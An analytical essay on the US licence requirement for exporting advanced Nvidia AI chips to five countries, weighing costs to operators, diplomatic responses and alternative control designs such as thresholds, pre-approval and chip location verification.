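Chip companies, local operators and some people in the partner countries would still object to licensing even if BIS answered every application on time. More licensing officers would shorten the wait, but a cloud company in Johor would still need US permission for chips that an American competitor nearby can import without it.

### Lost sales and idle data centres

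Before the November rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained to the Commerce Department that delays undermined American competitiveness, according to Transport Topics. It had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 on broader grounds. Its president, John Neuffer, said the government had rushed the rule without meaningful input from industry and risked "ceding strategic markets to our competitors", according to Mobile World Live's *SIA chief slates latest US AI chip curbs*. The association's members, which sell chips and chipmaking equipment, lose money when a sale falls through, but others bear most of the harm when a chip is diverted.

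In November Nvidia responded to the licence requirement by halting shipments, at least for now. Server makers have told buyers in all four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia won't let their orders ship, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story. Some bankers have also stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to rent computing power to ByteDance.

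Aolani's stalled loan is weak evidence of harm to ordinary buyers, though. The company planned to install about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, and the hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. That is about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the limit in the data-centre test. BIS wrote the test for arrangements like this one, so supporters of the rule would count the stalled loan as a success. The objection is stronger when a delay affects an operator with no Chinese customers.

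The available figures mix the two kinds of loss. On 17 November shares in two Malaysian suppliers to data centres, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by nearly 20% and YTL Power by nearly 10%, according to The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026). Investors may have been more worried about losing Chinese tenants than about slow licences. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that people in the industry estimate about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. YTL Power had also lost an eighth of its market value the week before, as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed.

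In the worst case considered by the Malaysian bank CIMB, data centres suffer six months of disruption and companies postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. CIMB estimates that this would lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so the overall effect would be small, even if some companies failed.

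The wait for a licence can be expensive for a single operator. The ten racks bound for Johor hold 720 chips, which would cost about $50 million at the price Aolani expected to pay. If the operator could rent out each chip for an assumed $3 an hour, it would forgo about $52,000 for each day it waited. That comes to $3.2 million, or 6% of the cost of the hardware, over BIS's average of 62 days, and at least $9.3 million, or 19%, over the 180 days or more that many exporters report. Much of this income would be delayed rather than lost, because racks that start work later can also stop later. But older chips earn less as newer ones arrive, and the operator has to pay for the empty building in the meantime.

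Uncertainty may do more damage than the wait. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects delays of months for new projects. He told CNA that "if you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits" (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*). UDN's *美國收緊AI晶片管制 駐泰業者* reports that a manager at a Chinese engineering company said at a conference in Bangkok that some of its potential clients had paused Thai projects. He had also heard that some data-centre owners wanted to sell but might not find buyers. A Japanese operator at the same event expected no direct effect on the industry.

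Supporters of licensing can reply that demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply. Its revenue in the three months to October was $116 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. On the day after BIS released the rule, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong". She forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Kress had a strong reason to reassure shareholders in the week after Jensen Huang resigned, and she spoke before the halt in shipments became public. Even so, if BIS delays a rack meant for Johor, Nvidia can probably sell it to a buyer elsewhere, such as in Texas.

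The size of Nvidia's business in the region is hard to judge from its accounts. The company booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but only 1% of its chips are used in Singapore, according to 2025 statistics cited in The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

This reply works better for Nvidia than for its customers. The Johor operator loses its place in the queue for chips, and strong demand elsewhere makes it harder to get another. The reply may also weaken over time if supply catches up, because a chipmaker with spare stock would have more need of customers such as smaller cloud companies. These companies belong to a group whose purchases from Nvidia nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

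Analysts and lawyers also disagree about how much work the customer checks will require. Ryan Fedasiuk, the think-tank analyst who supports the rule, told Hindustan Times that compliance could be as simple as collecting basic customer information, which companies should mostly have already. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some of this information and limits their Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to the Straits Times report on Malaysia's work with Singapore. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects much more work. It says operators may have to rewrite contracts to learn about their customers' customers, and find a reliable way to measure the computing power each group uses. The firm sells compliance advice, but its reading fits the text of the rule better. Fedasiuk is probably right about a Thai company that rents chips to ten local banks, but a cloud company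 with thousands of customers will probably face the work the lawyers describe.

### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

A refused buyer might buy Chinese chips, which would cost American companies a sale and leave BIS with no information about the end use. Whether this happens depends on what Huawei can supply. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). It aims to make roughly 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips this year, which would still fall short of demand. The revenue forecast is based on orders from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so exports are probably a small part of the business. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, also gets far fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC.

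The November rule may reduce what Huawei can export in the short term, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Johor will want more Huawei chips at home. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told The Standard that losing remote access would leave Chinese technology companies severely short of computing power, but also called it a "massive long-term catalyst for decoupling". If that leads Huawei and SMIC to build more factories, they could have more to sell abroad in a few years.

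Malaysia's government was seriously considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over national data, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* (September 2026). A purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, which suggests that few such sales had taken place before the licence requirement. Even if Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips, it would add only about 4% to Huawei's expected revenue from them this year.

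Malaysia was considering Huawei chips two months before it needed US licences for Nvidia's, so licensing can't have caused that interest, though it could make the Huawei offer more attractive. But the Trump administration warned in 2025 that using Huawei's 910C anywhere could violate American export rules, and an operator that also wants Nvidia chips has good reason to avoid that risk.

Performance also limits the switch to Huawei, whose chips still trail Nvidia's by a wide margin and are better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April, to Huawei's chips and software. A ministry that only wants to run a model like V4 could therefore manage with Huawei's chips, but a company training its own large model would lose much more by switching.

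China shows how far substitution can go when American chips are hard to get. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell to zero, although H200 sales later brought some of it back. But Beijing pushed buyers away from Nvidia. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips, according to Business Standard's *US and China have larger agendas to resolve, says Nvidia CEO Huang* (2025). Southeast Asian governments have been trying to keep access to American chips, so buyers there would probably switch more slowly than Chinese buyers did.

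### The advantage for American cloud companies

For most buyers in the five countries, an American cloud company is a more likely substitute than Huawei. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring chips into Singapore without a destination licence because they have US headquarters, while Singtel, Singapore's main telecoms company, can't. "Two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules," Ramkishen Rajan, an economist at the National University of Singapore, told The Business Times in *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*.

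Singtel expects little immediate effect. It has already installed 4 of the 6 megawatts planned for its AI cloud service, whose customers are mostly public agencies and researchers. It still has to get licences for the chips in the remaining 2 megawatts, even though the service is for Singapore only and BIS's concern is with chips that end up in Chinese hands. The American data-centre company Digital Realty sees a possible "better operating advantage", depending on how BIS applies the rule. But it mainly provides space for other companies' machines, and if a tenant owns the chips, where the tenant is headquartered may matter more than where Digital Realty is.

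The Brazilian software association ABES, which represents about 2,000 companies, complains of unequal competition between local companies and American subsidiaries. ABES speaks for companies that would have to apply for licences, but it says the rule could also affect universities and research centres, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026). Neither ABES nor the Brazilian government had estimated the cost when the rule took effect.

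The best defence of the exclusion is that US authorities can punish an American parent much more easily than a company with no American assets. BIS also gets monthly reports on these shipments, and American operators still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. These reasons justify trusting Amazon more than an unknown reseller, but they are weaker grounds for treating Singtel, a well-known company with public-sector customers, like that reseller.

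The exclusion may also work against the US aim of limiting Huawei's sales. A Malaysian bank that can't get its own chips can rent them from Google, but a government that wants control over national data may not want to depend on a foreign cloud company. Hendrichs counts telecoms companies, research institutes and government AI projects among the buyers the rule affects most, because they want to own their chips. They also have the strongest reason to consider Huawei.

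American companies may not keep their advantage. On 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centres abroad, and mentioned other penalties, according to The Jakarta Post's *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad* (2026). It is unclear whether the threat will become policy. If it does, an American company in Johor would avoid the licence but pay the tax, and Malaysia could lose investment from the companies BIS trusts most.

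### How the five governments responded

The destination requirement applies to both honest and dishonest buyers. It also puts five governments that consider themselves friends of the United States on a list of diversion risks. Their ministers have mostly responded by promising to cooperate.

Singapore has gone furthest in offering to cooperate. The day after the announcement, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help US officials check companies in the country, as his government did at Megaspeed in 2025, The Straits Times reports. He says Singapore knows exactly how the advanced chips in its data centres are deployed, which would be a good argument for lighter treatment if BIS could verify it. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Kevin Chen, a researcher at Singapore's RSIS, considers the rule a bigger problem for relations with Washington than new tariffs.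 He reads it as a sign of displeasure over national security, not as an attempt to raise revenue or win concessions for American business.

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", and the government promised to tell data centres not to serve the companies that the US had just blacklisted. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse", according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia had asked Washington for a list of the importers of Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Confidentiality rules may limit what BIS can share.

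Some Malaysian politicians worry about where this cooperation will lead. The opposition MP Wan Ahmad Fayhsal asked whether Malaysia would also have to impose sanctions on China if the US did, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. He was referring to Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States, which has an article on aligning export controls. The ministry had earlier said Malaysia would need to act only on shared concerns. China accounted for 17.7% of Malaysia's trade in 2025, more than any other country.

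Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said in The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026) that her country was a friend of the US but nonaligned, and that it used the chips lawfully. *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) reports that ten days later she asked data-centre operators to find out who their customers were and what they used the computing power for, which is close to the information BIS lacks. *Chip diplomacy* (2026), a Jakarta Post editorial, warned that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in a contest it has little power to influence.

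Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and to act against any that re-export them. She also warned that new projects might be unable to finish construction without US approval, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. The Thai technology executive Thuntee Sukchotrat points out that to find out who benefits from rented computing power, the authorities would need customer information that privacy and business-secrecy rules may protect (UDN's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口 泰國專家*). The same difficulty would arise in any of the five countries.

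Resentment is easiest to find in Brazil, though more among commentators than in the government. The government set up a task force and stressed that the US was requiring authorisation, not banning sales. According to Exame, Washington does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips and says it chose the country because its data-centre industry is growing quickly and Huawei runs cloud services there. The economist Igor Lucena suspects another motive, American anger over Brazil's regulation of big technology companies (Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*). Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts that the security concern is serious but argues that the US has turned trade into a permanent process of political authorisation.

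So far, the rule seems to have produced more cooperation than defiance. Supporters can argue that Indonesia might not have made its request to its operators if Washington had only asked. But three weeks of statements are weak evidence, and governments whose companies are waiting for licences have a strong incentive to sound helpful. If these governments inspect their data centres and BIS still approves few applications, they will have less reason to keep cooperating.

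### Licences in exchange for money and concessions

Because the US government can refuse a licence, it can also ask for something in return for granting one. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, Business Standard reports. In December he set a higher share, 25%, for the more powerful H200 and a comparable AMD chip, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If the 25% applied to the full $2.4 billion of H200s that Nvidia sold in China in the three months to October, the government earned $600 million, more than twice BIS's annual budget. Revenue on that scale would give the administration a financial reason to approve licences.

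Nvidia spent nearly $1.9 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, about three times as much as in all of 2024. Lobbying may not have won the licences, but a small server maker in Taiwan could not expect to negotiate directly with the president.

Controls have also become part of diplomacy. After BIS extended its blacklist to the affiliates of listed companies in September 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets and cited the new rule as part of its justification. The US then suspended the rule as part of a one-year trade truce, according to Transport Topics. In the Gulf, Washington wanted matching investment in the United States before it approved chip exports. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the broker eToro, told CNA that the November rule could give Trump a "fresh bargaining chip" for his meeting with President Xi that week. This is speculation, but case-by-case review would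 make such a trade easy because BIS could approve more sales without changing the rule.

In 2024, the US government made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to keep its access to Nvidia's chips and secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, according to The Decoder. This is a good example for supporters of discretion, because a fixed rule would have had difficulty finding the connection that worried officials and negotiating its removal. The January 2026 terms for H200-class chips brought in money and also require customer screening as a safeguard.

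Only some of these bargains make misuse less likely. Selling a stake in ByteDance or screening remote users can, but a 25% payment or a new factory in Ohio cannot. The licence requirements in the Gulf agreements are confidential, according to Nazak Nikakhtar, the former official who praised them, so outsiders can't check how much of the bargain concerns end use. The worry for a Malaysian applicant is that good security might count for less than a promise to invest in America.

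### Is a licence more predictable than a ban?

Supporters can argue that licensing is better for business than the likely alternatives. Under a ban, the Johor operator could not get the racks at all. If the US left sales unrestricted until the next scandal, the operator might build a data centre and then suddenly lose its supplier. Licensing gives it a legal way to buy the racks and, if the application is approved, usually four years to take delivery. Without licensing, Congress may choose harsher controls. One pending bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review and block chip exports itself. Some analysts told CNA that better oversight could raise Southeast Asia's standing with investors.

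The argument depends on companies having a clear way to apply, but in late November cloud companies were still complaining that nobody had told them how. The Straits Times article *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that analysts found several drafting errors in the rule. It also states that the measures would take effect after 90 days, apparently confusing the start date with the deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese companies.

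BIS could fix much of this without giving up its power to refuse licences. It could list publicly the evidence it wants from an operator with no Chinese customers, and explain what would count against an application. The operator might still wait two months for the ten racks, but it could tell its bank what it had to prove and when to expect an answer.

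## Ways to collect the information with fewer applications

BIS could learn some of what a licence application contains without deciding on every sale. It could exempt small orders, have exporters notify it before shipping or report afterwards, approve trusted buyers in advance, or require chips to transmit their location. These options save officers' time, but most reduce the chance of stopping a bad sale before the chips leave.

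| Design | What officials learn | When they learn it | Staff time per sale | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for every sale | The buyer, the chips and the stated use | Before shipping | Hours | Applications pile up |
| Licence above a volume threshold | The same, for large orders only | Before shipping | None below the threshold | Buyers split their orders |
| Advance notification | Whatever the form asks | Shortly before shipping | Minutes, unless officials object | A bad sale goes ahead if nobody reads the notice in time |
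| Monthly reports | The parties, the chips and the quantity | Up to about five weeks after shipping | Minutes | The chips have already gone |
| Approved buyers | A lot about one company | Before its first order | None after approval | The company changes |
| Licence for a year's purchases | The buyer's plans for the year | Before the first delivery | One review for many sales | The buyer orders for somebody else |
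| Location verification | Roughly where each chip is | After installation | None until something looks wrong | Chips go silent, and remote users stay hidden |

### Exempting small orders

A volume threshold makes sense if most orders are small but a few large ones account for most of the computing power. In a hypothetical year, 100 buyers in the five countries each place one order, for a total of 50,000 B200 chips. Sixty buyers order 10 chips each, 24 order 100 each, ten order 500 each and five order 1,200 each. The last buyer orders 36,000, the number Aolani planned to install for ByteDance. The Aolani project suggests that one buyer can order far more chips than the rest.

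The table applies three thresholds to the year's orders. The lowest is the 12 million TPP limit from the data-centre test. The middle one is the annual allowance for each recipient in the AI Diffusion Rule, and the highest matches the 1,000 GB300 chips in the draft the administration considered in early 2026.

| Licence needed above | Equivalent in B200s | Applications | Share of computing power covered | Share covered if the largest buyer splits its order |
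|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 million TPP per order | 333 | 16 | 94% | 22% |
| 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year | 747 | 6 | 84% | 12% |
| 54 million TPP per order | 1,500 | 1 | 72% | 0% |

If each application takes an officer eight hours, the lowest threshold cuts the work from 800 hours to 128 and still covers 94% of the computing power. But the largest buyer can avoid that threshold by splitting its purchase into 109 orders of at most 333 chips, and can avoid the highest threshold with 24 orders.

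An annual allowance is harder to avoid because BIS adds up everything a recipient buys. The largest buyer would need 49 companies to receive the chips, each with its own paperwork, which would be inconvenient but possible for someone buying billions of dollars' worth of hardware. If the limit applied by calendar year, a buyer could also take 747 chips in December and another 747 in January.

The Singapore case shows how sales can fall below a threshold even if nobody splits them deliberately. Aperia sold 917 servers in 41 transactions, or about 22 per sale. If every server had held eight H100s, the average sale would have totaled 2.8 million TPP, less than a quarter of the lowest threshold, and all the sales together about 116 million TPP.

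Some diversion is small. The research group C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, some bought through shell companies or research projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Most purchases on that scale would fall below any of the three thresholds. The best reason not to require applications for them is that they matter less for training large models.

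### Notification before shipping

Under a notification system, the exporter tells BIS about a sale and ships after a set period unless BIS objects. BIS already does this for some less powerful chips through a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). BIS limits which licence exceptions, including NAC, exporters may use for companies from restricted countries. In April 2024, it clarified that these limits apply wherever those companies are located (BIS 2024).

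A notice could contain everything in an application, including a description of the operator's tenants, but officials would fully review only the suspicious orders. If an officer spent half an hour on each of the 100 orders and another eight hours on each of ten suspicious ones, the work would take 130 hours, instead of 800 for a full review of every order. BIS would still see every order before the chips left, which it would not under any threshold.

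The risk of a notification system is that exporters can ship chips without review when officials are too busy to read the notices, whereas an unread application holds the chips back. BIS took an average of 62 days to finish an application in 2025, so a notice period of three or four weeks might often end before anyone had checked who owns the buyer. A notification system therefore suits an agency that can screen every notice promptly, even if it cannot investigate many of them.

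BIS could reduce the risk by using its existing power to tell individual companies that they need a licence, but it would have to do so before the notice period ended. Senior officials who want to see every licence might also want to see every notice.

### Reports after shipping

According to National Law Review, the monthly reports on chips for American-owned data centres in the five countries must list the chips, the date of each transaction, the parties' ultimate parent companies and any additional end users.

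According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier has until the first business day of the following month to report a shipment to BIS. The report for a shipment on 1 December 2026 would be due on 4 January 2027, nearly five weeks later. A trader would have time to move a rack from Johor to Shanghai before BIS learned of the original shipment.

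Reports can still help investigators. If Gigabyte had reported its Malaysian sale in late 2025, BIS would have had the names of the buyer and its parent company long before the rack turned up in Shanghai. A buyer who expects to appear in a government database may also be more careful. But reports reveal little about companies that rent the chips. Even if "additional end users" includes them, the supplier can name only those it knows about when it files.

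BIS could extend the reports to local buyers and combine them with a threshold. In the example, an annual allowance of 26.9 million TPP leaves 94 orders without an application. At ten minutes each, reading the reports on all of them would take about 16 hours. The reports would also help BIS detect buyers who split their purchases to stay under the threshold. If one buyer placed 109 orders, its name would appear in the reports 109 times. If it used 49 companies, BIS might see that they shared an ultimate parent or sent their chips to the same building. BIS would discover the splitting only after the first chips had arrived, but it could block the remaining shipments.

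That combination depends on someone adding up the numbers. A spreadsheet could do it if suppliers recorded names and addresses consistently, but companies trying to hide a common owner would avoid giving them consistent details.

### Approving the buyer once

BIS can review a company thoroughly and then let it buy without individual licences, as a "validated end user". National Law Review reports that the November rule abolished the version of this programme designed for data centres but kept the general one.

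The July 2026 approvals for the United Arab Emirates similarly remove the need for a licence if a transaction involves "only certain preapproved entities", according to Holland & Knight. So an approved company that buys through an unapproved distributor apparently still needs a licence, which keeps unknown middlemen out of the exempt trade.

Approving a company in advance can give BIS better information than an ordinary application. A company that can avoid dozens of applications this way has a reason to open its accounts, describe its tenants and accept inspections. BIS can also spend weeks reviewing one company that buys 36,000 chips, which it could not do for each order. Officials get this information before the first shipment, and they can withdraw the approval if the company stops cooperating.

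The danger is that the buyer that looks most suitable for approval may be the wrong choice. Megaspeed was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and having a Singapore parent would not have disqualified it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of Megaspeed, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". If BIS had relied on that kind of assurance in 2024, it might have made Megaspeed an approved buyer.

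An approval can also go out of date. In April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company. An approval tied to that site would have described a data centre Megaspeed no longer used. BIS would need approved companies to report new sites, owners and large tenants, and it would have to review each company again every year or two.

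Requiring approval also favours companies that have the resources for the process. A Thai operator that buys two servers a year would gain nothing from weeks of questions, so an exemption for small orders would suit it well.

A licence for a year's purchases is a more modest version of the same idea. The exporter would describe what a buyer expects to order over twelve months, and BIS would decide once. If one of the buyers of 1,200 chips in the example took delivery of 100 a month, one application would replace twelve. The officer would also see the size of the whole project, which is more revealing than an application for the first 100 chips.

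A one-year licence, instead of the usual four-year one, would give officials an occasion each year to ask whether the tenants had changed. But a front company could inflate its forecast of the chips it needs and pass the surplus on. BIS could guard against this by releasing the second half of the year's chips only after the buyer had shown where the first half was.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule combined them

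The AI Diffusion Rule combined most of these tools. It required licences worldwide, then removed most of the resulting work through exceptions and pre-approval. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) describes the aim as keeping large clusters of chips in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse.

The rule sorted countries into three groups:

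- **Close allies.** Exporters could send chips to 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, under a licence exception.
- **Most other countries.** BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for a country reached a cap. For most countries the cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s.
- **Embargoed countries and Macau.** BIS would presume denial.

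Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were all in the middle group.

The allowance of 26.9 million TPP came from the Low Processing Performance exception for small orders. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), this exception limited a recipient's yearly total but not the number of shipments. Another exception covered chips going to a factory or warehouse for development, production or storage, as long as no company from a restricted country owned the business.

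Large data-centre companies could apply for one of two approvals. A Universal Validated End User, from the United States or certain allied countries, could build data centres almost anywhere without further permission. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in those countries and could put no more than 7% in any other country. With a million chips, for example, it could put up to 70,000 in Malaysia. A National Validated End User could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but its approval covered particular locations and a set amount of computing power.

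Other applications went to licensing officers, who were to consider how sensitive the destination and end user were, how much computing power was involved and what security measures the recipient had agreed to.

The ten GB300 racks for Johor have a combined TPP of 38.9 million, so the cloud company could have imported six of them in a year under the small-order exception. Importing all ten would have required a licence. BIS would have applied a presumption of approval, and the racks would have used about 5% of Malaysia's cap. An American cloud company with universal approval could have installed the same racks without applying for a licence. Aolani's project would have needed more than one and a half times Malaysia's entire cap.

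This was a sensible way to save officers' time, because it reserved case-by-case work for mid-sized and large buyers without an approval. It was weaker as a source of information, because exporters would have filed no applications for shipments to the 18 allies. A Chinese company renting chips in Frankfurt would have been as hard to see as it is now. The caps also limited how many chips a country had, which is a crude way to control who uses them.

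### Why it was dropped, and what was to replace it

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies", according to Morrison Foerster. BIS's guidance a year later cited the burden on companies, damage to foreign relations and harm to American innovation, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026).

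The diplomatic objection applied mainly to the country groups and caps. Poland and Portugal, for example, are members of NATO but were not among the 18 allies. The exception for small orders raised no such objection, and BIS could have kept it, but the November 2026 rule abolished it along with the rest. A Thai company now needs a licence to buy a single server of B200s, while under the AI Diffusion Rule it could have bought up to 747 of the chips in a year without one. For small local buyers in the five countries, the new rule is stricter than the one BIS had called too burdensome. It is looser for buyers in countries like the Philippines, who need no destination licence.

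No exporter ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, so both sides of the argument about its costs rely on predictions. There is no record of how many buyers would have split themselves into several recipients, or whether the approvals would have attracted honest companies.

When BIS dropped the rule, it said it would issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). By that summer there were reports of draft controls on Malaysia and Thailand alone. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025) links the draft to a surge in chip shipments to the two countries. It resembled the destination requirement BIS adopted sixteen months later.

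The draft that the administration withdrew in early 2026 instead sorted sales by size. Its limit for simplified orders, 1,000 GB300 chips, was twice what the AI Diffusion Rule had allowed one recipient in a year. If BIS had applied the limit to each order separately, a buyer could have assembled a large cluster from simplified orders. The requirement that the largest buyers invest in American data centres would have given officials no information about end use.

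### Checking a chip's location

If a chip could verify its own location, the licensing agency could check whether it had stayed in Johor, which no application can show. Congress is close to requiring something like this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 5 December it was not yet law, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

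Software can estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Johor, and a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can only delay a reply, so a chip in Shanghai can't pass this test as one in Johor.

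The smuggler could have a different machine answer from Johor instead. To prevent this, the chip must sign its replies with a secret key that only it holds. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software includes a cryptographic check that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are genuine, but the check doesn't cover the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia.

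The industry has changed its position on whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's claim that Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster, who cosponsored the bill, has an interest in saying so, and he had nothing in writing. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require non-US cloud companies specialising in AI chip rental to use Fleet Intelligence, so that US officials could audit where the chips are. This largely refutes the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for chips whose owners cooperate.

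Owners who don't cooperate are harder to monitor. According to Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, operators install and manage the software themselves, and Nvidia cannot use it to switch off a chip. A smuggler can remove the software, and Nvidia would then stop receiving data from the chip, which might be in Shanghai, in storage or broken. The loss of data is still a useful clue if Nvidia or BIS follows it up, because an inspector can ask to see the chips. By the end of November the software covered more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than three projects the size of Aolani's would use. Nvidia had not said when the new requirement would take effect.

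The Chip Security Act may not lead to electronic tracking. The version the House committee passed gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose among several kinds, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a buyer can prepare for periodic audits, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case supports the point. Audits would also take far more staff time than collecting signals from the chips.

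The Chip Security Act would add another source of information by requiring chip manufacturers to report credible evidence of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A manufacturer that noticed that 500 chips had stopped responding in the same month might have to tell the government.

Even perfect tracking would miss remote use. According to a 2025 Mondaq article, a Chinese company's engineers reportedly took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, developed models on American chips in data centres there and planned to take the results home. Every chip involved could have reported its location accurately. The defence bill addresses remote access separately, through AI Overwatch Act provisions meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Location verification could therefore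 replace some hardware inspections, but BIS would still have to ask operators who their customers are.

### Hiring and equipping more officers

BIS could also keep requiring applications and hire enough people to handle them. Officers could then still ask about tenants and refuse the sale, which is the main advantage of licensing, and this might not cost much.

The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes 38 engineers and technical experts, who would cost about $308,000 each. In 2025 BIS closed about 170 applications for each person in its licensing and rule-writing unit. At that rate, it would need 14 more people to handle 600 applications for AI chips, if each took as much work as four ordinary ones. At the cost per person in the budget request, they would add about $4.3 million a year, less than 2% of BIS's 2026 budget. The number of applications is a guess, but even five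 times as many would cost about $22 million a year.

Exporters could cover the cost by paying a fee of $7,200 for each of those 600 applications. The operator of the ten racks, which cost about $50 million, would lose more than that in rent by waiting four hours. A buyer of two eight-chip servers would notice the fee more, since it would be around 0.6% of the price, so a fee based on the value of the order would be fairer. Congress would first have to change the law that forbids BIS to charge for applications. It should also make the fee payable on filing, whatever the decision, so that BIS has no financial reason to approve a sale. And it would have to let BIS spend the money on licensing, or the fee would add to exporters' costs without shortening their wait.

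Software could save officers time by rejecting incomplete forms, calculating TPP, translating company records and flagging buyers that share an address. If this routine work took up four hours of an eight-hour review and software halved that, each review would take six hours and the same staff could close a third more cases. The benefit would be greater if BIS kept applications, monthly reports and inspection results in one system, because an officer could see at once that a buyer had failed an inspection.

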